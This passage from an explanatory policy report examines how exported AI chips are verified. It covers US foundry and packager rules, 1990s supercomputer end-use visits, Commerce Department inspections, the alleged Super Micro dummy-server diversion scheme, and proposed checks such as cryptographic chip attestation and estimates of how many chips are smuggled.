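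The packagers also need to be trustworthy. BIS vetted the first 24 using public information and other material available to the government, and it can remove a company from the list. But unlike the laboratories that test the H200, an approved packager can earn money from the product it checks, and the rule doesn't require anyone else to repeat the count.

### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry's revenue, asked BIS for several changes, including an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. It considered these chips unlikely to be useful for AI training. A blanket exemption would bring back the splitting problem, because a packager could combine four such dies and pass 30 billion. The association anticipated this and offered to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or direct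 connections between dies.

It also asked BIS to exempt prototypes. Designers often share the cost of a single wafer, the disc of silicon on which a foundry prints its dies, and each receives a few hundred samples. The association suggested a cap of 600 bare dies, or 10 wafers, per production run for each end user. The risk seems small, since a front company would need 5,000 runs of 600 dies to collect three million.

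The association's complaint about timing is more serious. When the designer is not on a trusted list, the foundry needs the packager's attestation before it can ship the dies there. The package doesn't exist yet, so the packager can only attest to what it plans to build. A second count after packaging would fix this, but the rule doesn't require one.

The association also asked BIS to exclude "dummy" transistors, which do no computing but keep the chip's surface even during manufacture. These make no difference under the formula, because it treats the whole die as if it were full of transistors. Excluding them would replace a simple measurement of area with an inspection of the design, which BIS was trying to avoid.

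The rule lets companies that only test chips apply for the approved list. The association argued that only the company that assembles the package can confirm its transistor count.

### The missing licence requirement

The January 2025 foundry rule set the conditions for presuming that a chip was controlled, but the worldwide licence requirement for controlled chips came from a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that regulation. Warren argued in her letter that the foundry rule therefore no longer had a licence requirement to trigger, and that TSMC could once again supply unvetted intermediaries in third countries.

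Others disagreed about the law. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) advised clients that the due diligence rule remained in effect. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, believed many companies already read it that way, but asked BIS to confirm publicly that the rule still applied in case others took the looser view. Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim warned in The Star's *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* (2026) that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could still order custom chips. Warren also asked BIS for the foundries' quarterly reports, which would show how much checking had taken place.

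### The November 2026 amendment

In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule and restricted rented computing power. For foundries, the main change is that a low transistor count no longer helps certain customers. A Korean trade-press article by 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that the foundry and packager routes are now closed to designers with a location or ultimate parent in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, and to those in five countries that BIS named because of diversion risks. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up shell companies in South-East Asia and splitting their designs into dies with few enough transistors to pass.

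Exporters now need a licence for these designers' chips unless the designer is approved or authorised. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country can't be approved or authorised, so a Chinese designer's advanced chip needs a licence however small the chip is.

TSMC has told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, according to two people cited in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Chinese designers can generally still order older 28- and 40-nanometre chips if they don't use HBM or advanced packaging. Another source said some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect on 19 November.

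The change makes it much more important to know who the designer is. TSMC's guidance calls for closer checks on customers' locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. These checks rely mainly on documents, and a hidden owner can defeat them.

The authorised-designer route is especially vulnerable to front companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had planned to make authorised designers apply for full approval from April 2026, but its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. BIS needed more time to process applications, according to S&P Global. Until then, a front company in Taiwan or Japan that hid its Chinese parent well enough could pass as an authorised designer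 without anyone counting the transistors in its chips.

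## Visits to exported supercomputers in the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States tried to check exported supercomputers after delivery, whereas laboratories and foundries examine chips beforehand. This is the nearest precedent for verifying the capacity and end use of AI chips. The government rated the supercomputers on a single scale of processing power, as it now rates chips by TPP. From November 1997, the law required officials to visit every exported supercomputer above a set level on that scale in about 50 countries. Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), followed the results closely.

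### One Cray for India

In the 1980s a few companies made supercomputers and sold them one at a time, so the US government could negotiate terms for each sale. Japan was the main rival supplier, and the two countries had coordinated their export controls since 1984.

India wanted to buy an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The computer could produce a 10-day forecast in five hours, while weaker machines took more than 150, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. It could also help design nuclear weapons, and India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. American negotiators wanted their own people to operate the $15 million computer and the right to make surprise inspections. India objected that both demands infringed its sovereignty. By December 1986, after a year of deadlock, the Americans had reportedly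 dropped both demands.

The United States would not sell India the capacity it wanted. India had asked for a Cray X-MP/24, which has two processors, and the two governments signed a deal in October 1987 only after India settled for a less powerful system (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). The next month, a minister told the upper house of India's parliament that the United States would release the single-processor X-MP/14, but that the X-MP/24 was "not considered releasable" (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, 1987).

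The final terms evidently kept some American presence at the site. According to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*, the computer stood under direct US security at a weather forecasting centre in New Delhi until 1994. Officials at Cray, the seller, said that the safeguards in the sale were enough to prevent diversion, according to a press account reprinted as *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021).

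The government wrote conditions of this kind into "security safeguard plans", which the end user had to sign. A plan could limit who used the computer, in person or remotely, and give inspectors access to its usage logs. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) adds that the end user might have to let officials or the exporter's staff inspect the computer at short notice and review the programs run on it. Some plans also provided for remote electronic monitoring. An inspector with a year of logs and the programs would have had good evidence of end use.

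By 1998 the Commerce Department was using almost none of these powers. Its officials told GAO that they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered exporters ultimately responsible for monitoring the plans, which meant that companies had to monitor their own customers.

### A measure that dated quickly

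The government measured a computer's capacity in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Like TPP, this was a calculated maximum, and it adjusted for the length of the numbers the processor worked on:

MTOPS of one processor = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + bit length ÷ 96)

The adjustment equals 1 for 64-bit numbers. A Pentium II, an ordinary desktop processor of 1998, ran at 350 million cycles per second and could do one operation per cycle on 80-bit numbers:

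350 × (1/3 + 80 ÷ 96) ≈ 408

GAO gives the same figure, 408.33. For computers with several processors, the formula added the processors' ratings, with discounts for how they were connected.

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 had 50 countries that raised military or proliferation concerns, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Sales to these countries needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS (roughly the power of five Pentium IIs) if the buyer was military, and above 7,000 MTOPS if the buyer was civilian. Between those two levels, exporters decided for themselves whether a customer was civilian. Licence approvals for high-performance computers fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997.

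The government raised the civilian limit to 12,300 MTOPS in July 1999 and to 20,000 in February 2000. A 2001 rule in the Federal Register raised the Tier 3 limit again, from 28,000 to 85,000, about 12 times the 1996 civilian limit. In 1999, Apple began selling a desktop computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS. An H200 does about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or about 67 million MTOPS.

Officials raised the limits because they thought they could no longer control the weaker machines, even though those machines still had military uses. Johnson (2000), a GAO official, told the Senate in *Export Controls* that the designers of the Joint Strike Fighter had used computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. Nuclear blast simulations ran on machines of about 10,500 to 21,000 MTOPS. Johnson also criticised the government for basing the new limits on what manufacturers said their next processors would do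 rather than on actual sales.

Each change also altered what officials could verify. Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reports that a US review panel opposed the sale of a Cray computer because American staff could not enter the site, which a Cray official called a "black hole". The government then stopped defining computers below 7,000 MTOPS as supercomputers. The machine no longer needed a security plan, so the sale could go ahead with the site still closed.

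Even an accurate rating could become outdated after a computer was exported. Owners of some models could add processor boards without the manufacturer's help or knowledge. They could also link many small computers, none of which needed a licence, into one powerful system. GAO asked government agencies for evidence that countries of concern had secretly upgraded American machines and received none. Officials had visited few of the machines by then, so this is only weak evidence that no secret upgrades had occurred. GAO proposed that the government consider rating each computer at the highest level it could reach, or requiring physical changes that would prevent upgrades. A laboratory that certifies AI chips faces a similar problem, because disabled processing units might be re-enabled after certification.

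### Computers for Russian weapons laboratories

In September 1996 the California company Silicon Graphics sent four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratories. They were worth $650,000, according to the Arms Control Association, and the company had no licence. Silicon Graphics (1997) said it had understood that the laboratory would use them for environmental research.

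Wisconsin Project's *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* reports that, at almost the same time, the White House refused IBM and Hewlett-Packard licences for similar sales to the same laboratory. Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs* says those applications gave a similar purpose, environmental modelling and nuclear safety. The government therefore rejected an explanation that Silicon Graphics had accepted. The buyer's identity was enough to reveal the problem without any instrument.

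A second case involved a middleman. In October 1997 the New York Times reported that 16 IBM supercomputers had reached a weapons laboratory in the closed city of Arzamas-16 after the government had refused a licence. The State Department's spokesman believed the computers were "precisely where we did not want them to be" (quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy). According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), a Moscow company had supplied them, and IBM cut ties with an overseas reseller that refused to help recover the machines.

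An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 counts of breaking export laws and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Silicon Graphics later pleaded guilty to two felonies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the company's penalties were $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 in a civil case that also covered other exports.

American inspectors do not seem to have discovered the Silicon Graphics computers in Russia's weapons laboratories. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the sales, a senator cited Russia's minister of atomic energy as the source of the news that the laboratories had five American supercomputers, four of them from Silicon Graphics.

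### A visit for every computer

Congress responded in the defence authorization act for fiscal 1998, which became law on 18 November 1997. The text remains in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*. An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Commerce and four other agencies then had 10 days to object, and if any one of them objected in writing, the exporter needed a licence. Commerce also had to visit every such computer after delivery and explain to Congress any visit it did not make.

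GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 938 notifications between February 1998 and March 1999. The agencies objected to 101, mostly because they suspected that the buyer had links to military or weapons work. Commerce eventually approved 16 of these sales, denied six and returned the other 79 applications without a licence. Nine of the 101 involved buyers that had received similar computers without a licence under the earlier rules. Commerce pointed out that nine was only 2.61% of those earlier exports. GAO agreed that the number was small but thought it proved that the process could identify suspect buyers. Some exporters avoided the process by cancelling their applications and sending computers just below 2,000 MTOPS.

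The visits went less well. In 1997 special teams from Commerce had visited 19 sites with high-performance computers. The law now required hundreds of visits a year. These are GAO's figures for the first year:

| Country | Computers exported | Visits completed | Share visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
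| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Other countries | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Outside China, Commerce visited 103 of 199 computers and had planned or requested visits to most of the rest. Its teams, usually of two agents, travelled for two or three weeks and also met with local businesses on these trips. Limited staff and time therefore caused part of the shortfall outside China, while the shortfall in China resulted from a lack of permission.

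### China's terms

Until June 1998, China refused on grounds of sovereignty to let American officials check exported computers. That month the two governments reached a nonbinding understanding on end-use visits. China would not apply it to the 105 computers already delivered since the new law. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese end-user certificate that the understanding required, because American exporters did not yet have to obtain one. Commerce regulations required the certificate only for computers shipped after 11 February 1999. Commerce told GAO that it would be futile even to request visits to the 187 computers not covered by the understanding.

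According to Johnson, China understood the terms to mean that American requests for visits were not binding and that the Chinese government decided whether and when a visit took place. On this understanding, a Chinese ministry would do the checking, and American diplomats could attend only if invited. China would allow no check more than six months after a computer arrived, so a buyer could know when its obligations ended and wait until then.

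An inspection on these terms could still reveal that a computer had never reached its buyer. It would be much less likely to catch a buyer that moved the computer in the seventh month or had its own government's help. GAO's staff ran into similar limits when China refused to let them visit one of the three sites they had asked to see in Beijing.

### What a visitor could see

The Commerce Department gave its officials a list of things to check. They had to record the computer's serial number and, if possible, find out whether anyone had upgraded it. If the buyer had passed the computer on, they had to find its new address. They also asked who had remote access and why, and looked for signs of military ownership and for security that seemed too strict for a commercial building.

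Commerce rated all 104 completed visits "favourable", meaning that an official had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with its export terms. That total leaves out the clearest violation found during the visits. In the same period, officials found that two computers sent to a distributor had apparently gone on to a military user, but Commerce had not finished that check when it compiled its figures.

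The visits worked for checking location when officials could get in. If officials chose sites without regard to risk and always noticed a missing computer when they reached the right address, a diverted machine outside China had about a 52% chance of being caught in the first year. In China the chance was about 0.5%.

Use was harder to verify. Officials at the Department of Energy's laboratories, who ran supercomputers, told GAO that it was easy to conceal what a computer was doing. A weapons designer, for example, could run a weather program during the visit. The officials doubted that Commerce's visitors could tell, partly because the visitors had no training in computers. Experts could find out by examining the data inside the machine, but this would be expensive and intrusive.

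GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), a later audit of visits for all kinds of dual-use goods, examined 428 checks from fiscal 2000 to 2002 in countries of concern and found 62 favourable ratings for items that no agent had seen. Agents carried out 104 of the checks at the office of the importer, which was not always the company using the goods. GAO contacted 25 companies that had received goods, and only five had a copy of the licence conditions they were supposed to obey. About two-thirds of the agents who answered GAO's survey said that compliance was easy to assess for digital computers, but the laboratory officials' warning suggests that some of them were overconfident.

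In a better example from the same audit, government engineers spent a day in February 2003 learning about a set of chip-making tools and how to tell whether a factory was using them as its licence allowed. They then inspected the equipment in China and concluded that the company had complied. The training clearly helped, but a chip-making tool's use is easier to check than a computer's, because the tool is designed for a narrow range of work and leaves physical products behind.

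### How the visits faded

William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls, wanted to choose which computers to visit. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Report* (1999), he called the requirement to visit every one an example of "good intentions leading to wasteful government expense". More than half of the computers his officials had visited were at utilities, communications companies and financial firms. Some members of Congress wanted the requirement enforced, and a House bill, *HR 1962*, would have stopped exports of computers above 2,000 MTOPS until Commerce had finished the overdue visits.

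Commerce also told GAO that visiting every computer would soon be impossible because computers were becoming faster and cheaper. It offered no analysis of when that would happen and could not name any other check it had skipped for lack of staff. But computers were improving fast enough that a requirement to visit every one above 2,000 MTOPS would soon have covered ordinary office machines.

Congress dealt with this by letting the threshold rise. Until 1999 the visit requirement stayed at 2,000 MTOPS even when the President raised the other limits. An amendment that October tied it to the threshold for advance notification, which was 12,500 MTOPS when the Federal Register (2000) set out the new link. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, by 2004 exporters had to file post-shipment reports only for computers above 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the original threshold. Two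 years later the government replaced MTOPS with a new measure, "adjusted peak performance", in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

Members of both houses introduced bills to repeal the visit requirement (Congressional Research Service, 2003), but the requirement was still in the April 2026 printing of the U.S. Code's *Title 50*. The regulations that implement it now mostly require paperwork. The eCFR's *High performance computers* requires the exporter to submit the buyer's name and address and the computer's serial number by the end of the month after shipment. Licence applications for high-performance computers must still address security safeguards, according to a copy of the rules on CustomsMobile.

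### What carries over to AI chips

Exported AI chips far outnumber the supercomputers of the 1990s, but they may not require more visits, because AI chips tend to sit together in the same buildings. Commerce struggled with 390 computers in a year, while BIS approved about 880,000 AI chips for China in roughly six months. If buyers put all 880,000 in data centres of 10,000 chips each, they would fill 88 sites, fewer than the 104 computers that Commerce visited in the first year of the mandate. Each site would take much more work, because 10,000 chips fill about 1,250 servers and the inspector would have to check a random sample of them. Smaller data centres would mean more sites to visit.

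Concentrating chips in one place also makes resident inspectors more affordable. At about $27,000 each, 10,000 H200s cost $270 million, or 18 times the price quoted for India's Cray, ignoring inflation, so a permanent team would add little to the total. The team would have a harder job than the guards in New Delhi, though, because a large AI data centre runs many kinds of jobs and its customers may regard their programs as trade secrets. A weather centre runs much the same forecast every day, so unfamiliar work stands out.

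China's refusals are more discouraging, because inspectors would still need permission to enter even with better technology. India accepted American conditions when few other countries could sell it a supercomputer. The United States now has less leverage over China, which has itself held up imports of approved H200s. An exporting country could make access a condition of the sale, but it would need to do so before shipping. By the time of the 1998 understanding, American companies had already delivered 105 computers that no official would be able to inspect.

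Fixed capacity limits are becoming outdated again. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, above the main control threshold of 4,800. Regulators can raise the threshold, as they did in the 1990s, but each increase removes controls on chips powerful enough to have worried them a few years earlier. If they leave it unchanged, more consumer products come under control and inspectors have more to check.

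Resellers remain a weak point. In 1998, GAO found that one computer company had listed resellers as end users and had given "resale" as the purpose of several sales. Another company required its resellers to identify the final buyer and supply a statement of end use. AI chips can go through just as many resellers, so a verifier needs such a statement before deciding which building to visit.

The best results of the 1990s came from reviewing buyers before the sale. Government reviewers refused the Russian laboratory that Silicon Graphics supplied, and the notification system identified nine buyers that had already received computers unchecked. Reviewing the buyer works less well when it is a cloud company, because its customers may not have signed up at the time of the sale. Commerce's visitors in 1998 asked who had remote access. A bank or telephone company might have given them a short list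 of employees, but a cloud company's list can change every day.

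## Commerce Department inspections and the Super Micro dummy servers

BIS sends officials abroad to inspect exported goods and question the buyers. It calls these visits end-use checks, although they mostly confirm who has the goods and where they are.

A pre-licence check happens while BIS is still considering an application. An official visits the would-be buyer to find out whether it is a real business with a plausible need for the goods and somewhere secure to keep them. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits after delivery to see whether the item is where, and with whom, the exporter said it would be.

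A pre-licence check can happen only if someone applies for a licence. In 2024 and 2025 a company in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand generally needed no licence to buy NVIDIA's chips unless it had a parent in an arms-embargoed country. If officials visited a buyer that needed no licence, they first did so after the servers had arrived.

Export control officers, who are BIS agents posted to American embassies and consulates, do many of the checks. Embassy trade staff and agents on short trips from the United States do the rest. In 2024 BIS had about a dozen of these officers, and the one in Singapore covered South-East Asia and Australia. BIS typically completes somewhat more than 1,000 checks a year, but these cover every kind of dual-use item, not only AI servers.

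Officials then rate each check as favourable, unfavourable or unverified. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), its internal watchdog, audited this process in 2026 and found problems at almost every stage. BIS had no detailed procedures for end-use checks, and staff did not always pass the evidence they collected to their supervisors, according to Commerce OIG (2026). An unfavourable rating did not always lead to an investigation. The OIG also criticised how BIS picked high-risk shipments to check. BIS accepted four of the OIG's six recommendations.

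### China and the Unverified List

Under a 2004 understanding, BIS must send a request to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce for each inspection in mainland China. The ministry sets the date and sends an official along. These terms are better than those of 1998, but the buyer still gets plenty of warning and the ministry can still delay the inspection.

BIS gained some leverage in October 2022 by announcing a timetable for checks. If a host government holds up a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of putting the buyer on its Unverified List. After another 60 days, it starts moving the buyer to the Entity List, which is much more damaging. The ministry soon allowed more visits, and in December BIS took more than 20 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after checking them.

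The Unverified List names foreign companies that BIS has been unable to verify, often because its officials couldn't find them or get into their premises. Being listed is not a finding of guilt. American exporters may still sell to a listed company, but they can't use licence exceptions. Before shipping goods that need no licence, they must get a signed statement in which the buyer describes the end use and agrees to cooperate with a check. In one update, BIS added 18 companies whose "legitimacy and reliability" it could not verify and removed five, according to Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter.

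BIS can add companies that evade inspectors directly to the Entity List. Export Compliance Daily reports that BIS added 32 names to the list in September 2025, 23 of them in China, and gave evasion of end-use checks as one of the reasons.

The 60-day deadline and these penalties only work if BIS keeps track of which checks have been done. In June 2026, a second audit, by Commerce OIG (2026), concluded that BIS was not effectively monitoring post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong. Managers had not made sure that the open checks the auditors reviewed had taken place.

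The Unverified List also does not help with a buyer that is easy to find, welcomes the inspectors and shows them a warehouse full of servers.

### Staff and money

BIS is a small agency for the job. Its funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, growing by $97 million, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, according to GAO. Much of the recent increase went to enforcing controls against Russia and to a new office for the security of telecommunications supply chains. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

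The budget has since started to grow faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) listed $239 million for the defence-related part of its work, about double the 2024 amount, with more money for enforcement at home and overseas. For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration asked Congress for a total of $450 million. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would fully close the gap, and they also blame outdated technology.

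In *Protect U.S. Critical and Emerging Technology*, a statement of its goals for September 2025, BIS had already promised to carry out more checks and raise enforcement outcomes by 15%. A 2025 law now requires it to report to Congress on end-use checks every year, although Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* notes that Congress could already request this information. The number of checks is easy to misread, because a check that a fake can pass counts as much as a good one.

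### The servers in the warehouse

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three men connected with Super Micro, a Californian server builder: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed sales in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". One of them has since pleaded guilty. The following account is the prosecution's and has not been tested at trial.

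According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang arranged for a company in South-East Asia (Company-1 in the indictment) to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 from there. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

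Prosecutors gave dollar values rather than numbers of chips, but the number of chips can be estimated from server prices. An eight-chip server of this type costs roughly $300,000 to $500,000. At those prices, $510 million buys 1,000 to 1,700 servers, or about 8,000 to 14,000 chips. The full $2.5 billion buys 5,000 to 8,300 servers, or about 40,000 to 67,000 chips. Prosecutors have not said that all of these servers went to China.

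Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, describes how the staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of managing the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

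Prosecutors say that the group set out thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of Super Micro's products, in warehouses where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real ones. Super Micro's auditors visited one such warehouse in August 2025. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department post-shipment verification due in December. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, moved them onto the dummies and their boxes, and repacked the dummies. A surveillance camera filmed them doing this. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment also says that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

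The Justice Department describes the December staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, but does not say in its summary whether the inspector was fooled. The government may well have had doubts by then, since the attorney general said in December 2026 that the investigation had been going on for more than a year. The August audit looks like the clearer failure, because the replicas came through it well enough that someone used them again four months later.

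### The state of the case

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His plea doesn't prove the charges against anyone else. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang is a fugitive.

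On 8 December 2026, prosecutors charged a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who heads a Chinese electronics company and is also at large. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used his companies to hide orders placed for Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, and for customers in China. Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a text message that Liaw allegedly sent Shao in July 2025: "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" NVIDIA had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

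Megaspeed says that its business is lawful. Shortly before the new charges, Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's co-founder, told lawmakers that his company had found no evidence of Megaspeed diverting chips. That is very weak evidence against diversion if NVIDIA's staff only counted servers and read labels.

Super Micro, which is not a defendant, says that the alleged conduct broke its own rules and that its current leaders knew nothing about it. *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) quotes an NVIDIA spokesperson who calls enforcement "rigorous and effective" and points out that NVIDIA does not service diverted machines.

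### Why a larger sample would not have helped

The share of bad items, p in the sampling formula, was very high in this case. If the warehouse held only replicas, p was 1, and any server an inspector picked would have been a replica.

The problem was that s, the chance that the test recognises a bad item, is 0 when an inspector only reads labels. Reading 5,000 labels instead of five would not have exposed the dummy servers, because their serial numbers were correct.

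Suppose instead that the inspector uses a test that recognises 95% of replicas. The number of servers they need to test, for a 95% chance of catching the fraud, falls as the fraud gets larger:

- If every server is a replica, one test is enough.
- If one server in 10 is a replica, it takes about 30.
- If one in 100 is a replica, it takes about 315.

When dummies have replaced all or nearly all of the real servers, a good test on a handful of machines works better than a weak test on all of them. A smuggler could respond by keeping some real servers in stock, but then couldn't sell those servers in China. The inspector also has to choose which machines to test, because a host who chooses them could pass the inspection with only a few real servers.

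The formula assumes that each test succeeds or fails independently, but replicas made in the same way tend to pass or fail together. Suppose that an inspector has a 50% chance of being able to tell these particular replicas from real servers by looking inside them. Looking inside five leaves the chance close to 50%, rather than the 97% the formula gives, because if the first one looks convincing, so will the others. It is better to use two different kinds of test on a few machines than one kind on many.

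The inspector also affects s. A careful auditor might have opened a case or asked for a power cable when a "friendly" one would perhaps not have. The allegation that Liaw told the compliance team to "speed up their compliance review" matters for the same reason. A test's value depends on the inspector's willingness to find something, which is harder to guarantee when the inspector works for the seller.

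### Better tests and what they cost

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors physically probe the equipment to see that it works, examine labels for signs of tampering, and check the identity of everyone who shows them around against names supplied in advance. Switching a server on is the obvious way to do the first check, and a non-working replica fails it immediately.

A smuggler could next put a cheap working computer inside the case, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking the chip's cryptographic identity. Each recent NVIDIA data-centre chip contains a secret key that is not supposed to leave the chip. The inspector connects a laptop to the server and sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key, and the laptop uses NVIDIA's records to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip with the right identity. Because the inspector picks a new number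 each time, the owner can't replay an old signature.

The inspector should first disconnect the server from any outside network. Otherwise a dummy could forward the number to the real chip in China and send back that chip's signature. All eight chips should also answer while the inspector watches, in case the owner has one real server and moves its chips from rack to rack.

This is fairly easy in a data centre, because the machines are already running. It is harder in a warehouse, where the inspectors would have to bring a technician and arrange a suitable power supply. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts at full load, which is more than an ordinary wall socket can supply, although it needs less to start up and answer a question. The inspectors might get through only a few servers in a day, but the figures above show that a few would have been enough in this case.

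Inspections seem inexpensive compared with the chips. If a visit by two trained people with their equipment costs $25,000, which is a guess, it costs less than one H200. Two visits a year to each of the 88 large data centres that could hold all the chips approved for China would then cost $4.4 million, or about 1% of the budget requested for fiscal 2027. Trained staff and permission to enter are probably harder to get than the money.

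Checking electricity use is easier and requires no access to the servers. If Company-1 had run 5,000 to 8,300 servers at 10 kilowatts each, it would have needed roughly 50 to 80 megawatts, not counting cooling. A utility bill or the local substation would show whether it had anything like that much power. Servers in boxes use no power, so a low bill doesn't prove that they are gone. But a buyer would need a good reason to leave $2.5 billion of equipment in a warehouse while it loses value, and the alleged false leases suggest that the group expected somebody to ask. Avellar and Grunewald similarly point out that an inspector with only a rough idea of how many chips there should be can still notice that the building is too small for them.

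It helps inspectors to have a current list of the servers that should be at each site. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, but these record what companies have shipped over time rather than what is in a building today, and its general record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep inventory logs. Without a list for each site, the owner can always say that missing servers are at another one.

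Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests as an alternative to on-site inspections. BIS would choose a few serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate, where staff would check that they were genuine and send them back. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, since data centres already replace faulty chips. One study found that about 0.45% of a fleet of 1,056 NVIDIA chips needed replacing each year.

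That comparison works better for small samples. At a replacement rate of 0.45%, a data centre with 10,000 chips replaces 45 a year. Recalling five more would add little to that, and would be enough to expose an owner who had sold all the chips. Recalling 300, to have a good chance of finding that 1% were missing, would raise the number of swaps to nearly eight times the normal level. The deadline is also less strict than it sounds, because a flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours. A smuggler who still controlled the chips could get a few of them back in time, though perhaps not without leaving a trace at customs.

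A live video tour is the cheapest substitute for a visit. An auditor can direct it remotely and ask the staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes it harder to pass off a recording or AI-generated video as live. But a video tour would have been no better than a visit at detecting the replica servers unless the auditor had also asked someone to turn them on.

### How many chips get through

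Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten cases, which together give a minimum. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with the researcher Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), mentions one estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

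Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) have built statistical models that use reported smuggling cases and try to account for undetected ones. The results are very uncertain. In a 2025 CNAS report, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Most of the uncertainty comes from one number that can't be observed directly, which is the share of smuggling that stays hidden. If h is that share, then:

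total smuggled = known cases ÷ (1 − h)

For example, if 50,000 smuggled chips are known and half of all smuggling is hidden, the total is 100,000. If 90% is hidden, the total is 500,000. Feldgoise uses the same two percentages to explain why the estimates vary so much. We can't tell from the known cases which percentage is closer to the truth, because smugglers who get caught may not be typical of those who don't.

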